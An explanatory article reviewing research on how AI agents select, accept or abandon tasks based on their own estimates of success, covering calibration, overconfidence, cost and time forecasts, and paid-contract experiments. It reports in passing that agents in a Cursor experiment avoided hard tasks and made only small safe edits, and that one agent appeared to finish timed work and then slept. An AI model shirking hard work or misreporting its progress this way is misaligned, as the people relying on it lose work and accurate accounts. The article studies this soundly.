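# How AI agents choose tasks according to their own estimates of their ability

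## What does it mean for an AI agent to choose a task by its own ability?

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a code editor or a web browser, over many steps to reach a goal. In the simplest arrangement, a person decides what the agent should work on. Increasingly, though, agents make some of those decisions themselves, such as which job to take, how hard a problem to attempt, and when a piece of work is finished or hopeless. These decisions are called task selection. An agent can base them partly on its self-assessed competence, meaning its estimate of the probability that it will succeed.

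Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes an example from early 2026, in which he set 16 copies of Claude, the model made by his employer Anthropic, to write a compiler for the C programming language. No manager assigned the work. Each agent started in a fresh container, read the notes left by earlier sessions, and picked something to do, typically a failing test or a bug. It claimed the job by writing a small text file, such as parse_if_statement.txt, into a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same job, the version-control software forced the second to pick another. Carlini reports that agents mostly took the "next most obvious" problem.

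The "obvious" bug could be the one the agent was surest it could fix, or just the one at the top of the test log. Carlini's account covers which tasks the agents took but doesn't include their estimates of their own chances of success.

In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin describes an experiment at Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, in which agents of equal status claimed tasks from a shared file. The agents avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, and work continued for long periods without progress. Lin calls these agents risk-averse, which fits the pattern but doesn't establish its cause. They may have doubted they could fix the hard problems, or they may have had a leaning toward short edits. Cursor then split the roles so that planner agents created tasks and worker agents finished them, and most of the coordination trouble went away. This doesn't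 establish the cause either, because a worker with an assigned task has much less left to choose.

### Forms of task selection

Taking a bug from a list is only one of the ways in which an agent can select its work. Experiments and working systems supply examples of at least six:

- Accepting or declining a single job. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, offered models nine coding contracts in a row. A model that accepted gained $1 for success and lost $1 for failure.
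- Picking from a menu. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, showed 20 models two tasks at a time. The model named one and then had to start on it.
- Setting a difficulty level. Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, used a game with six potions, some needing two ingredients and some four. On each turn the model chose which potion to attempt before guessing at the recipe.
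- Dividing a job into subtasks. Carlini's prompt told each agent to break the problem into small pieces and work out what to do next. How small the pieces should be depends partly on how much the agent can manage at once.
- Inventing a goal. Wang and colleagues also gave models "free time" with a command line and web access, and no task whatever.
- Stopping. *Good Judgment, Bad Advice* (2026) sets out the options at a decision point in a long job: continue, investigate further, recover from an approach that keeps failing, or abandon a task that the agent is very unlikely to complete within its remaining budget. In that design a separate controller model makes the judgement about the agent. In Cursor's setup the agent's own model had a large say, and Lin found that Claude Opus 4.5 tended to stop earlier than GPT-5.2 and hand back control.

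### Ability, preference and reward

Suppose an agent chooses an easy bug over a hard one. At least three things could explain the choice: the agent's estimate of its ability, a preference for one kind of work over another, and the reward on offer. "Preference" here means a disposition to choose one thing over another, as Wang and colleagues use the word, and implies nothing about whether the model feels anything. Psychologists have long explained people's choices similarly. John William Atkinson, who developed expectancy–value theory in the 1950s and 1960s, combined a person's expectation of success with the value they place on the task.

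A toy model illustrates the difficulty. An agent choosing between two bugs scores each one by multiplying its estimated probability of success by the reward for success, then adding a term for how much it leans toward or away from that kind of work. It takes the bug with the higher score. Real agents may not weigh these factors so neatly, and the numbers are invented.

| Agent | Estimated success (easy / hard) | Reward (easy / hard) | Leaning (easy / hard) | Score (easy / hard) |
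|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubts its ability on the hard bug | 0.9 / 0.4 | 1 / 1 | 0 / 0 | 0.9 / 0.4 |
| Dislikes the hard bug's kind of work | 0.9 / 0.9 | 1 / 1 | 0 / −0.3 | 0.9 / 0.6 |
| Earns less for the hard bug | 0.9 / 0.9 | 1 / 0.5 | 0 / 0 | 0.9 / 0.45 |

All of them take the easy bug, so an observer who sees only the choice can't tell them apart. If the reward for the hard bug rises to 2, the agent that dislikes the work scores that bug at 1.5 and the agent that used to earn less for it scores it at 1.8, so both switch to it. The agent that doubts itself scores it at 0.8 and still takes the easy bug. Better feedback about its own record might lead the doubting agent to switch, if its doubts are mistaken, but wouldn't affect the others.

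Economists faced this problem long before there were AI agents to study. Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, illustrates it with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. If the other player refuses, both get nothing. Proposers often offer an even split, which experimenters had taken as evidence of a preference for fairness. Manski worked out the best offer for six hypothetical proposers, each with one of two aims and one of three beliefs about how likely the other player is to accept an offer of a given size. The aims were to maximise their own payoff or to maximise the product of both players' payoffs, a strong form of fairness. Four of the six offer an even split, and two of those four care only about their own money. He recommended asking people for their probabilities directly instead of inferring their expectations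 from their choices.

An experimenter who skips that step and assumes that the agent's estimate equals its measured success rate can misread the agent's choices. Manski's work on schooling describes a similar mistake. If young people ignore their own ability when they forecast what an education will earn them, a researcher who assumes they take it into account may wrongly conclude that they don't care about the earnings. Likewise, an experimenter who knows that an agent fixes 40% of hard bugs can't assume that 0.4 belongs in the table above, because the agent chooses by its own estimate, which could easily be 0.9.

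Experiments on language models address the problem in different ways, but only partly. Barkan and colleagues come closest to Manski's recommendation. They held the stakes fixed, drew every contract from the same collection of Python tasks, and asked the model for both a probability and a decision on each contract, so their data contain both self-assessment and choice. However, the choice is narrow because the model can only accept or decline each contract.

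Wang and colleagues studied preference, and measured models' choices without asking for estimates of ability. In one experiment, a model could choose between a shorter and a doubled version of the same task. Some tasks were tedious, such as converting Fahrenheit to Celsius, and others were creative, such as writing metaphors. A model that only wanted to write less would choose the short version equally often for both kinds of task, so a difference at the same output length suggests that the kind of work matters. This is a good design, but it doesn't fully rule out ability as an explanation. A long alphabetical sort offers many chances for a clear error, while a long list of metaphors offers few, so a model that expected to make mistakes would show a somewhat similar pattern.

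*Motivation in Large Language Models* (Nahum, Sklar and colleagues, 2026) tried to manipulate what drives task choice in five older models of the GPT-4o generation. The models first rated tasks on interest, challenge, value, mastery and fear. The ratings fell into a "want" factor (interest, challenge and value) and an "able" factor (mastery and fear), which had a correlation of 0.66. The models then chose between two tasks, one of which had an added sentence. They were more likely to choose that task when the sentence promised $1,000 for success, and they strongly avoided it when the sentence warned that it was probably too difficult. However, the warning also said that the model's effort would make no real difference. This lowers the task's apparent value as well as the apparent chance of success, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

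### Measuring an agent's estimate of itself

An agent can estimate its chance of success before it attempts a task (in-advance confidence) or after it finishes the work but before anyone has graded it (after-the-fact confidence). *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a bug in a login service. Before any coding, an agent that had read the issue and the code put the chance of a successful fix at 72%. A reviewing agent that saw the finished patch put it at 92%, but the patch failed.

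An agent deciding whether to take a job can use only the confidence it has before attempting it. Its confidence afterward helps it decide whether to submit the work or check it again. Measuring the two separately takes some care with models that reason at length before replying, because such a model can solve a short problem in its hidden reasoning and then report an "in-advance" estimate after finding the answer. Barkan and colleagues therefore switched reasoning off for their short coding tasks.

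One way to judge an agent's estimates is to compare their level with the actual results. An agent is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that it succeeds on about 70% of the tasks to which it gives a 70% chance of success. A simpler summary is overconfidence, which is the average predicted success rate minus the actual success rate, when the difference is positive.

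Discrimination is an agent's ability to give higher estimates to tasks it will succeed at than to tasks it will fail. The usual measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly picked success received a higher estimate than a randomly picked failure, with a tie counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

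Take an agent that attempts four tasks:

| Task | Estimate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | Success |
| Second | 0.8 | Failure |
| Third | 0.8 | Success |
| Fourth | 0.7 | Failure |

The estimates average 0.8, and half of the tasks succeed, so overconfidence is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. AUROC compares the estimate for each success with the estimate for each failure, which makes four pairs. The first task's estimate (0.9) is higher than both failures' estimates, for 2 points. The third task's estimate (0.8) ties with the second's, for half a point, and is higher than the fourth's, for 1 point. The AUROC is therefore 3.5 / 4 = 0.875.

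This agent ranks its tasks well but is far too confident. Subtracting 0.3 from every estimate gives 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4, which removes the overconfidence but leaves AUROC at 0.875 because the order hasn't changed. An agent that answers 0.5 every time also has no overconfidence on these four tasks, but its AUROC is 0.5, so its estimates are useless for telling one task from another. Zero overconfidence doesn't guarantee calibration either. An agent that gave 0 to both successes and 1 to both failures would have the right average even though every estimate was wrong.

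Which of these qualities an agent needs depends on the kind of choice. An agent picking one bug from a list where all the bugs pay the same needs only a correct ranking, so the agent above would be right to start with the first task even if its estimates were inflated. An agent deciding whether to accept a single job also needs the level of its estimate to be right, because it has to compare its chance of success with what it would lose by failing. The same is true when it decides whether to abandon a job that is going badly. The combination in the example is realistic, since most of the models that Barkan and colleagues tested ranked tasks better than chance but overestimated their success.

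### From single questions to long tasks

Much of this vocabulary comes from work on question answering. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, asked what models know about their own knowledge, and distinguished two quantities. P(True) is the probability a model gives that a particular answer, which it has already proposed, is correct. P(IK), for "I know", is the probability that it will answer a question correctly, with no answer yet on the table. In present terms, P(True) is after-the-fact confidence and P(IK) is in-advance confidence, both for single questions. (The line of research is a little older still: Kadavath and colleagues named a 2020 paper by Mielke and colleagues as perhaps the closest to their own.)

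"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" describes training models to predict P(IK), the probability that they know the answer to a question. Models trained only on trivia could predict, to a significant degree, which mathematics and coding questions they would get right, but their probabilities were poorly calibrated on those questions.

An agent that seems to choose tasks by its own ability may be judging only how hard they are in general. Kadavath and colleagues raised this concern about models that predict their own successes, since knowing how hard questions are would help just as much in predicting anybody's successes. To check, they compared two models of roughly equal ability that had trained on different text. Each was somewhat better at predicting its own results than the other's, which suggests some knowledge specific to the model. However, the effect of training on a model's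 own record rather than the other model's was small.

Whether an agent will complete a task of many steps is a different question, and researchers took it up later. The earlier studies of in-advance confidence that Barkan and colleagues surveyed in 2025 all covered only single-step tasks. Kaddour and colleagues define P(IS), for "I succeed", as the probability that an agent running on a given model succeeds at a task, given the information available at the time. Naming the capital of France only takes recall, but fixing a bug takes a series of file edits, commands and tests, and an agent could judge each step correctly and still misjudge its chance of completing the task. If a repair took ten steps, each with a 95% chance of going right, and no mistake could be undone, the repair would succeed only about 60% of the time. Agents can notice and undo some of their mistakes, so a good estimate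 has to include how often that will happen. An agent halfway through a repair has also seen error messages and test results that it lacked at the start, and may have reason to revise its estimate.

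## Can agents predict which tasks they will complete?

Agents can predict which tasks they will complete to some extent. In most experiments, they rank tasks by their chance of success a little better than random guessing would, but they greatly overestimate how often they will succeed, and doing the work doesn't reliably improve their estimates. Almost all of this evidence covers how agents judge their ability, not how they choose tasks, because researchers picked the tasks and asked only for estimates. The exception is an experiment with open problems in mathematics, where the model picked its own problems.

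### Before the work starts

Barkan and colleagues began with short coding problems. They showed models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families each of the 1,140 Python problems in a test set called BigCodeBench, and asked how likely the model was to solve it in a single attempt. To encourage caution, they told the model that it might have to solve the problem later, and that failing would then have very serious consequences. Separately, each model wrote a solution to each problem, and the researchers tested it.

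Every model still overestimated its success rate, though most ranked the problems better than chance. In the GPT and Llama families, more capable models were no better at this than weaker ones. In the Claude family, overconfidence fell with each step up in general capability, and AUROC appeared to rise. However, most Claude models ranked the problems less accurately than several GPT and Llama models.

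The rise in AUROC is stronger evidence of self-knowledge than the fall in overconfidence. A model that predicts 90% for every problem becomes less overconfident just by solving more of them, while its AUROC stays at 0.5. However, the AUROC trend comes from a handful of models, the newest of which is Sonnet 4.5 from 2025.

*The Self-Execution Benchmark* (Ezra, Weizman and Azaria, 2025) tested only whether models could rank questions by difficulty, using 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad exam for language models. The questions were split into groups of four, and the model sorted each group from easiest to hardest for itself. It answered every question in separate sessions. Questions it answered correctly counted as easier than those it got wrong, and ties were broken by answer length, with shorter answers counting as easier. A model's score was the share of pairs it put in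 the right order, so guessing would give 50%. Larger models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, OpenAI and Google scored around 70%, and smaller Llama, Qwen and Mistral models around 60%.

Reasoning at length before replying didn't improve the models' predictions. Four reasoning models answered 88.2% of the questions correctly, against 80.1% for four comparable models without reasoning, but the two groups ranked the questions about equally well (68.3% with reasoning and 68.7% without).

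Most of this score probably reflects the length of the answers. If a model answers 80–88% of questions correctly and its mistakes fall at random across the groups, it gets both questions right or both wrong in roughly 70–80% of pairs. The order of those pairs depends only on how many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) each answer took. The test also doesn't separate difficulty for one model from difficulty in general, the concern Kadavath and colleagues raised three years earlier.

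More recent models are overconfident too. *Blind Spots* (2026) compares small models with a frontier model, GLM-5.2, on tasks that agents carry out by typing terminal commands. Before acting, each model estimated its chance of success from the task description alone. GLM-5.2's average estimate was 13 percentage points above its actual success rate. The gap was 22 points for Tmax-9B and 38 for Qwen3.5-9B, two of the small models. On a harder set of tasks, all the models lowered their estimates, but by less than their success rates fell, so the gaps grew to 15, 24 and 41 points.

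In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra select 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it believed it had at least a 50% chance of proving or disproving, and give a probability for each. The researchers removed 13 after an audit, and the model attempted the other 87. Its probabilities had an AUROC of 0.714. That is fairly good given that the model had already left out conjectures it thought it was unlikely to resolve, since a mixture of easy and hopeless problems would be easier to rank. But the AUROC doesn't measure whether the model selected well, because it doesn't cover the conjectures the model passed over.

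### During and after the work

Barkan and colleagues expected agents' estimates to improve during a long task. They tested this on 499 of the 500 real software bugs in SWE-bench Verified, leaving out one that caused technical trouble. Five OpenAI models and five Claude models could each make up to 70 tool calls per bug, which was rarely too few. A tool call is a single action, such as running a command. After every call, the agent estimated its chance of fixing the bug with the calls it had left, and it gave a last estimate after submitting its fix. The researchers told the agents that accurate estimates mattered more than successful repairs.

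All ten models were overconfident, and only GPT-4o, the weakest of them, became substantially less overconfident as it worked. Every Sonnet model became more overconfident. Four models were significantly better at distinguishing tasks they would complete from tasks they would fail at the end than after the first call: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1, and GPT-5.1 with reasoning switched off.

The Sonnet models' discrimination improved at first and then fell below its starting level. Their confidence rose quickly on the bugs they would eventually fix, which separated those bugs from the rest. It then rose slowly on the bugs they would fail to fix, which narrowed the gap. Several Sonnet models recovered much of their discrimination when they reviewed the fix they had submitted.

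The reasoning models in this experiment were o1, GPT-5.1 at medium effort, and Sonnet 3.7 and 4.5 with up to 4,096 reasoning tokens. Barkan and colleagues had expected reasoning training to encourage models to recognise when they were going wrong. The reasoning models did no better than the others on overconfidence or discrimination, and in some cases did worse. Ezra and colleagues also found no benefit on much shorter tasks, so the result doesn't seem specific to one benchmark, though both studies used models from 2025 or earlier.

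Kaddour and colleagues had a second agent, the assessor, make the estimates. It ran on the same model as the agent doing the work, but it could only read and search the code. The researchers drew 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark in which a fix changes an average of 107 lines across about four files. Before the work, the assessor saw the task and the existing code. During the work, it saw the working agent's record up to 25%, 50% and 75% of its steps. Afterward, it saw the finished patch (the set of changes to the code). In one version it was told just to judge whether the patch was correct, and in another it was told to look for bugs first.

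The table gives the average estimate, with AUROC in brackets. Some averages come from adding the reported overconfidence to the actual success rate, so they may be off by a percentage point because of rounding.

| What the assessor saw | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and code, before the work | 70% (0.62) | 99% (0.53) | 64% (0.64) |
| First 25% of the work | 67% (0.53) | 87% (0.49) | 58% (0.62) |
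| First 50% | 63% (0.51) | 80% (0.64) | 37% (0.52) |
| First 75% | 47% (0.53) | 67% (0.64) | 17% (0.52) |
| Finished patch | 73% (0.58) | 77% (0.51) | 61% (0.55) |
| Finished patch, looking for bugs | 61% (0.55) | 62% (0.57) | 47% (0.64) |
| *Actual success rate* | *35%* | *22%* | *27%* |

The errors were mostly overestimates. Across all models and methods, the assessor gave at least a 70% chance of success in 62% of its predictions about attempts that failed. It gave less than a 30% chance in only 11% of its predictions about attempts that succeeded.

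Agreement between models did not make their predictions reliable. Before the work began, all three assessors made the same pass-or-fail prediction on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. The models agreed so often because nearly all their estimates favored success, which was usually the wrong prediction on tasks this hard.

Favouritism toward a model's own work doesn't explain the overconfidence either. In a smaller test with 25 tasks, the GPT and Gemini assessors were both overconfident about both models' patches. Both also rated GPT's patches higher than Gemini's, the GPT assessor by 23 points and the Gemini assessor by 19.

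For all three models, estimates made before the work had a higher AUROC than estimates made after it, although the assessor had seen strictly less. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking patch distracts the assessor from how hard the task is. In one case, the task was to support a new dark-mode setting in a web browser. The assessor first estimated a 45% chance of success, noting that the exact name of a setting would be hard to find without outside documentation. After seeing a neat patch, it raised its estimate to 82%, but the patch failed.

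The difference may not exist, though this explanation of it is reasonable. The 95% confidence interval for GPT's AUROC runs from 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and from 0.46 to 0.70 after it. For Claude, the intervals are 0.49 to 0.78 and 0.42 to 0.67. The experiment's 100 tasks, with as few as 22 successes for Gemini, are enough to establish the overconfidence beyond much doubt, but not to show when the assessor best distinguishes successes from failures.

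Even taken at face value, an AUROC of 0.62 would help an agent only a little in choosing its own work. If an agent that succeeds on 35% of tasks saw two at random and took the one with the higher estimated chance of success, it would succeed about 40% of the time, compared with 35% if it tossed a coin and 58% if it always knew which tasks it would complete.

### Asking the assessor to find bugs

Telling the assessor to look for problems before giving its estimate reduced overconfidence for every model. One patch added a missing identifier to the search results of OpenLibrary, an online book catalogue. The ordinary assessor judged it a sensible one-line change and estimated an 85% chance of success. The bug-finding assessor read further and found that another part of the code would still leave the identifier out. It estimated 25%, and the patch did fail. Across all finished patches, the share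 of failures that received an estimate of 70% or more dropped from 72% to 45%. Looking for problems roughly doubled the cost per patch, from $0.23 to $0.52.

There are two ways for an instruction like this to improve the numbers. The assessor might find real faults, in which case its estimates would fall further for bad patches than for good ones. Or it might become gloomier about everything, which also reduces overconfidence when most patches fail, but without any better idea of which ones. To tell these apart, Kaddour and colleagues compared how far the estimates fell on each kind of patch:

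| Model | Fall on patches that worked | Fall on patches that failed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points |

The instruction lowered GPT's estimates by about 0.1 whether or not the patch worked, so their order barely changed and AUROC didn't improve. Gemini's and Claude's estimates fell more when the patch failed, which suggests that the assessor found real faults, but neither difference is statistically significant (p = 0.18 and p = 0.09).

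The researchers also tried correcting GPT's ordinary estimates with Platt scaling, which fits a curve from stated probabilities to known results. They measured calibration by expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between predictions and success rates across bands of stated probability. Platt scaling reduced GPT's ECE from 0.42 to 0.01, while bug-finding reduced it to 0.30.

An assessor could achieve an ECE of 0.01 without knowing which patches will succeed, by giving every patch the same 35% chance when about 35% of them succeed. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) excludes ECE when choosing the best method in one comparison, because methods that give all their predictions nearly the same score can achieve an almost perfect ECE.

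Discrimination is sometimes much better on other kinds of work than on SWE-bench Pro. In *Confidence Comes from Experience*, the AUROC of a language model's judgements ranged from 0.63 to 0.96 across the tests with Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone. With Gemini 3.5 Flash on AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps, setting aside the 10% of tasks with the lowest confidence raised success on the rest from 80.5% to 89.2%, so nearly all of the discarded tasks must have been failures.

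### Why confidence rose in one study and fell in the other

The Sonnet models in the study by Barkan and colleagues grew more confident as they worked. In the study by Kaddour and colleagues, the assessor built on Opus 4.5 went from 58% to 17%. Both studies had Claude models fix bugs, so the results seem to conflict, but the designs differ in almost every respect:

| | Barkan and colleagues | Kaddour and colleagues |
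|---|---|---|
| Who estimates | The working agent | A separate assessor on the same model |
| When | After every tool call | At 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps |
| What the prompt asks | The chance of success with the remaining calls | Whether the approach is sound and whether there are signs of confusion |
| Claude models | Sonnet versions up to 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |
| Tasks | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro, which is harder |

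The choice of Claude model probably isn't the main reason for the difference between the two studies. In the second study, the average estimates for GPT and Gemini also fell during the work, while in the first only GPT-4o became much less confident. Something about the design or the tasks seems to have affected all the models in the same way.

Who was estimating may explain part of the difference, but probably not all of it. A working agent is carrying out a plan, whereas an outsider sees failed commands and half-finished edits. But agents that rate themselves don't always grow more confident. In the main experiments on long tasks in *Last Step Matters* (2026), models reported their own confidence with each tool call, as in the first study, and the average fell to 65% by the end of the run.

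The wording of the prompt and the material shown to the assessor probably affect its estimates a good deal. The Opus assessor estimated a 17% chance of success when it had seen three quarters of the work and was told to consider signs of confusion. It estimated 61% when it saw a finished patch without the messy record of how the agent produced it. The final quarter of the work may have justified some of that increase, but the actual success rate was 27%, so the first estimate was too low and the second far too high. Settling the matter would require asking both the working agent and an outsider the same question about the same runs, which neither study did.

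For an agent deciding whether to give up, the direction in which its confidence moves matters less than whether the change differs between successful and failed runs. In the study by Kaddour and colleagues, the change was mostly similar in both, and average confidence on successful runs stayed within 5 points of that on failed runs. Opus's confidence was weakly related to the outcome, but in the wrong direction, falling by 46 points on successful runs and 38 on failed ones. A rule that stopped runs when confidence dropped sharply would have stopped slightly more of the successful runs than the failed ones. *Last Step Matters* likewise found that confidence early in a long run is a weak predictor of failure.

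Some mid-run results overstate how well agents predict success because failed runs tend to last longer. If a researcher pools the estimates from every step of every run, the late steps come disproportionately from failures. An agent whose confidence simply fell over time would get a good AUROC even if its estimates had nothing to do with the task. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) demonstrates this with simulated household tasks. In one test, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, gave an estimate of exactly 50% at the start of every task, yet its pooled AUROC over all steps was 0.784.

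Barkan and colleagues avoided pooling by comparing all tasks at the same step. But when a run ended early, its last estimate stayed in the comparison, so run length could still have influenced their later figures somewhat.

### Forecasts of time and cost

An agent with a deadline or a budget also has to judge how much of it a task will use. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to forecast their token use on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The agent could inspect the code and run preliminary commands, but was asked to estimate its token use instead of producing a fix. The researchers compared these forecasts with the average use in four real runs.

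Forecast and actual token use correlated at 0.39 at best, for the tokens that Sonnet 4.5 wrote. All the models underestimated their use. Their errors were largest for the tokens they would read, which make up most of the cost because an agent's whole conversation goes back through the model at every round. Actual figures ran into the millions, while the forecasts clustered at much lower values. Some of the error is unavoidable, since the most expensive of the four runs of a task typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest. Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 also spent more than twice as much on the forecast as on the task, while GPT-5.2 spent less than 6% as much.

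Forecasts of time err in the other direction. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked three recent agents how many minutes they would need for each of 222 tasks, and timed them in separate runs with no time limit. The tasks included exam questions, coding, computer use and automated research.

| Agent | Forecasts that were too high | Median forecast | Median actual time | Typical error |
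|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 15 minutes | 6 minutes | 3.8 times |
| GPT-6 Astra | 66% | 15 minutes | 10 minutes | 2.9 times |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 63% | 15 minutes | 13 minutes | 2.6 times |

The forecasts did rise roughly in proportion to the real times, so the agents had some sense of which tasks were long. They may have overestimated because models learn about the length of tasks largely from text about people. In a preliminary test, Fable 5's time estimates for a skilled professional were about four times as long as its estimates for itself, and Sol's were about three times as long. Perhaps the models adjust too little for being faster than people, but the experiment wasn't designed to test this.

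Agents do better when they can look at a clock. When researchers told Astra to work for a set period, it typically missed by a factor of only 1.18. In 14 of the 158 runs they could classify, however, it appeared to finish and then slept. Agents could also say afterward how long a run had taken if its record contained timestamps and similar clues. Without those clues, Sol's typical error rose from a factor of 1.07 to 5.38.

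The agents in these studies overestimated their chances of success, underestimated their token use and overestimated the time they would need. General optimism can't explain all three errors. The token and time studies used different models and tasks, so a single agent might not misjudge both in these ways. If one did, and relied on its own forecasts, it would tend to accept jobs that exceeded its token budget and turn down jobs it could finish by the deadline.

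A trial run may be a better guide to cost than the agent's own forecast. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) describes a method that runs a new coding task once, measures the cost, and uses it to predict what the same task would cost with other instructions and levels of effort. The predictions had a correlation of 0.72 with actual costs, but the test covered only five tasks. The figure isn't directly comparable with the 0.39 that Bai and colleagues found, because this method uses a measured run of the same task. The method is also less useful for deciding whether to take on a one-off job, since the agent has to attempt the job to get the measurement.

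## Do agents accept and decline work according to their confidence?

Agents mostly accept and decline work according to their confidence, as long as the stakes stay the same. In the most direct test, models accepted paid coding jobs when they estimated a high enough chance of success and declined the rest. But many models overestimated their chances so much that they accepted far too much work. When other researchers raised the penalty for failure, most models hardly changed their decisions, so it's doubtful that agents weigh their confidence against what they stand to lose.

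### When a job is worth accepting

Suppose a job pays G if the agent succeeds and costs L if it fails, and declining pays nothing. An agent with a chance p of success makes pG − (1 − p)L on average by accepting. This is above zero when

p > L / (G + L).

A risk-neutral agent, which cares only about its average profit, should accept every job above this threshold and decline every job below it. If success pays $1 and failure costs $1, the threshold is 0.5. If failure costs $9 instead, the threshold rises to 0.9. If failure costs nothing, the agent should accept every job.

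An agent can apply the rule only to its own estimate of p. With $1 stakes and a threshold of 0.5, an agent whose estimate is 0.2 too high accepts jobs with a true chance of success as low as 0.3, and loses an average of 40 cents on the worst of them. If its estimate is 0.2 too low, it declines jobs that would have earned it up to 40 cents on average. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove for a similar decision that the expected loss grows with the size of a constant bias in either direction.

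An agent choosing from a menu should take the job with the highest average payoff. In this example, failure is free, and the agent judges the easy task correctly but believes its chance at the hard one is twice what it is:

| Task | Pays | True chance | True average payoff | Believed chance | Believed average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Hard | 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |

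The agent chooses the hard task and receives 0.3 less on average than it would from the easy one. If both tasks had a reward of 1, the agent would value the hard one at only 0.6 and choose the easy one. This kind of overconfidence therefore leads an agent to choose a harder task only when its reward is larger.

Overestimating the chance of success on every task can have the same effect. An estimate of 0.3 has more room to rise than an estimate of 0.9, so general overconfidence tends to narrow the gap between the estimates for easy and hard tasks. At the extreme, an agent that gives every task a 100% chance of success takes whichever one offers the largest reward.

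### Nine contracts at a dollar each

Barkan and colleagues tested the accept-or-decline decision with real coding tasks. They first identified 271 Python problems that all their models solved and 193 that all of them failed. A run of nine contracts can mix solvable and unsolvable tasks in 2⁹ = 512 ways, and the researchers used each pattern once, filling it with randomly chosen problems. Exactly half of the contracts were therefore solvable. (They adjusted the set slightly for two models that came out later.)

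For each contract, the model gave its estimated chance of success and its decision on a single line. If it accepted, it had to write the program, and it received the result and its total profit before the next contract. If it declined, it received no information about whether it would have succeeded.

Let a be the share of solvable tasks that a model accepts, and b the share of unsolvable tasks. Each solvable task it accepts earns $1 and each unsolvable one loses $1, and the two kinds are equally common, so the expected profit per contract offered is

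½a − ½b = ½(a − b).

A model that perfectly predicted which contracts it could complete would earn an average of 50 cents per contract. Accepting every contract, declining every contract, or deciding by coin toss would earn nothing on average.

A model can therefore earn more just by declining more, without getting better at telling the tasks apart. Suppose a model gives every task an estimate of 60%, 80% or 95%, and the solvable tasks tend to get the higher ones. With invented numbers, its profit depends on the lowest estimate at which it accepts:

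| Lowest estimate accepted | Solvable tasks accepted | Unsolvable tasks accepted | Profit per contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100% | 100% | $0.00 |
| 80% | 90% | 70% | $0.10 |
| 95% | 60% | 30% | $0.15 |

This model's estimates average 83%, and its AUROC is about 0.68. Since every estimate is above 50%, a risk-neutral model that acted on them would accept every task and earn nothing. With the same estimates, accepting only tasks rated at 95% would earn 15 cents.

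Claude Sonnet 3.5 improved in much this way. By the fifth contract it was accepting about half of what it was offered, the same rate as a perfect judge. Its profits rose even though its AUROC didn't improve and its average estimate fell much less than its acceptance rate. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned far more by the ninth contract than on the first, with only slight gains in AUROC. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its acceptance rate, and its profit stayed near zero. More capable models tended to learn more from experience, though Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model. Even at the end, every model's average estimate was above 50%.

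The prompt may have caused some of this caution. It included a warning that some contracts were very challenging, and that accepting a contract and then failing was a sign of overconfidence. The warning can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4.1 received it too and did not change its behavior.

The choice of tasks also limits what the experiment reveals about self-knowledge. Every model could solve the solvable tasks and none could solve the others, so a model that judged only how hard a problem was for models in general would have done as well as one that knew its own abilities.

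An earlier post, *Do LLMs know what they're capable of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025), simulated the same kind of choice by applying a threshold to the models' estimates, so the models made no decisions. With the threshold at 0.5, the simulation accepted every contract for GPT-4.1 and earned nothing. With the threshold at 0.97, the best value given GPT-4.1's actual record, it earned about 10 cents per contract.

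Correcting the threshold helped only when the model could solve a moderate share of the tasks. If a model can solve nearly all of them, accepting everything is close to the best policy, and if it can solve almost none, declining everything is close to the best. The models ranked tasks too poorly to improve on either policy.

### Whether the decisions were rational

The models' contract decisions were roughly rational given their stated probabilities. Barkan and colleagues grouped the contracts by how much money the model had made or lost so far. Within each group, they found the cut-off in stated confidence that best separated accepted contracts from declined ones. For every model, these cut-offs correctly predicted nearly all of the decisions. On this evidence, the models acted on their estimates and lost money because those estimates were too high.

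The cut-offs were mostly well above 50%, which the researchers interpreted as risk aversion. A rational agent is indifferent between accepting and declining at its cut-off. If u(w) is the value it places on having w dollars, and q is its cut-off when it has that much, then

q × u(w + 1) + (1 − q) × u(w − 1) = u(w).

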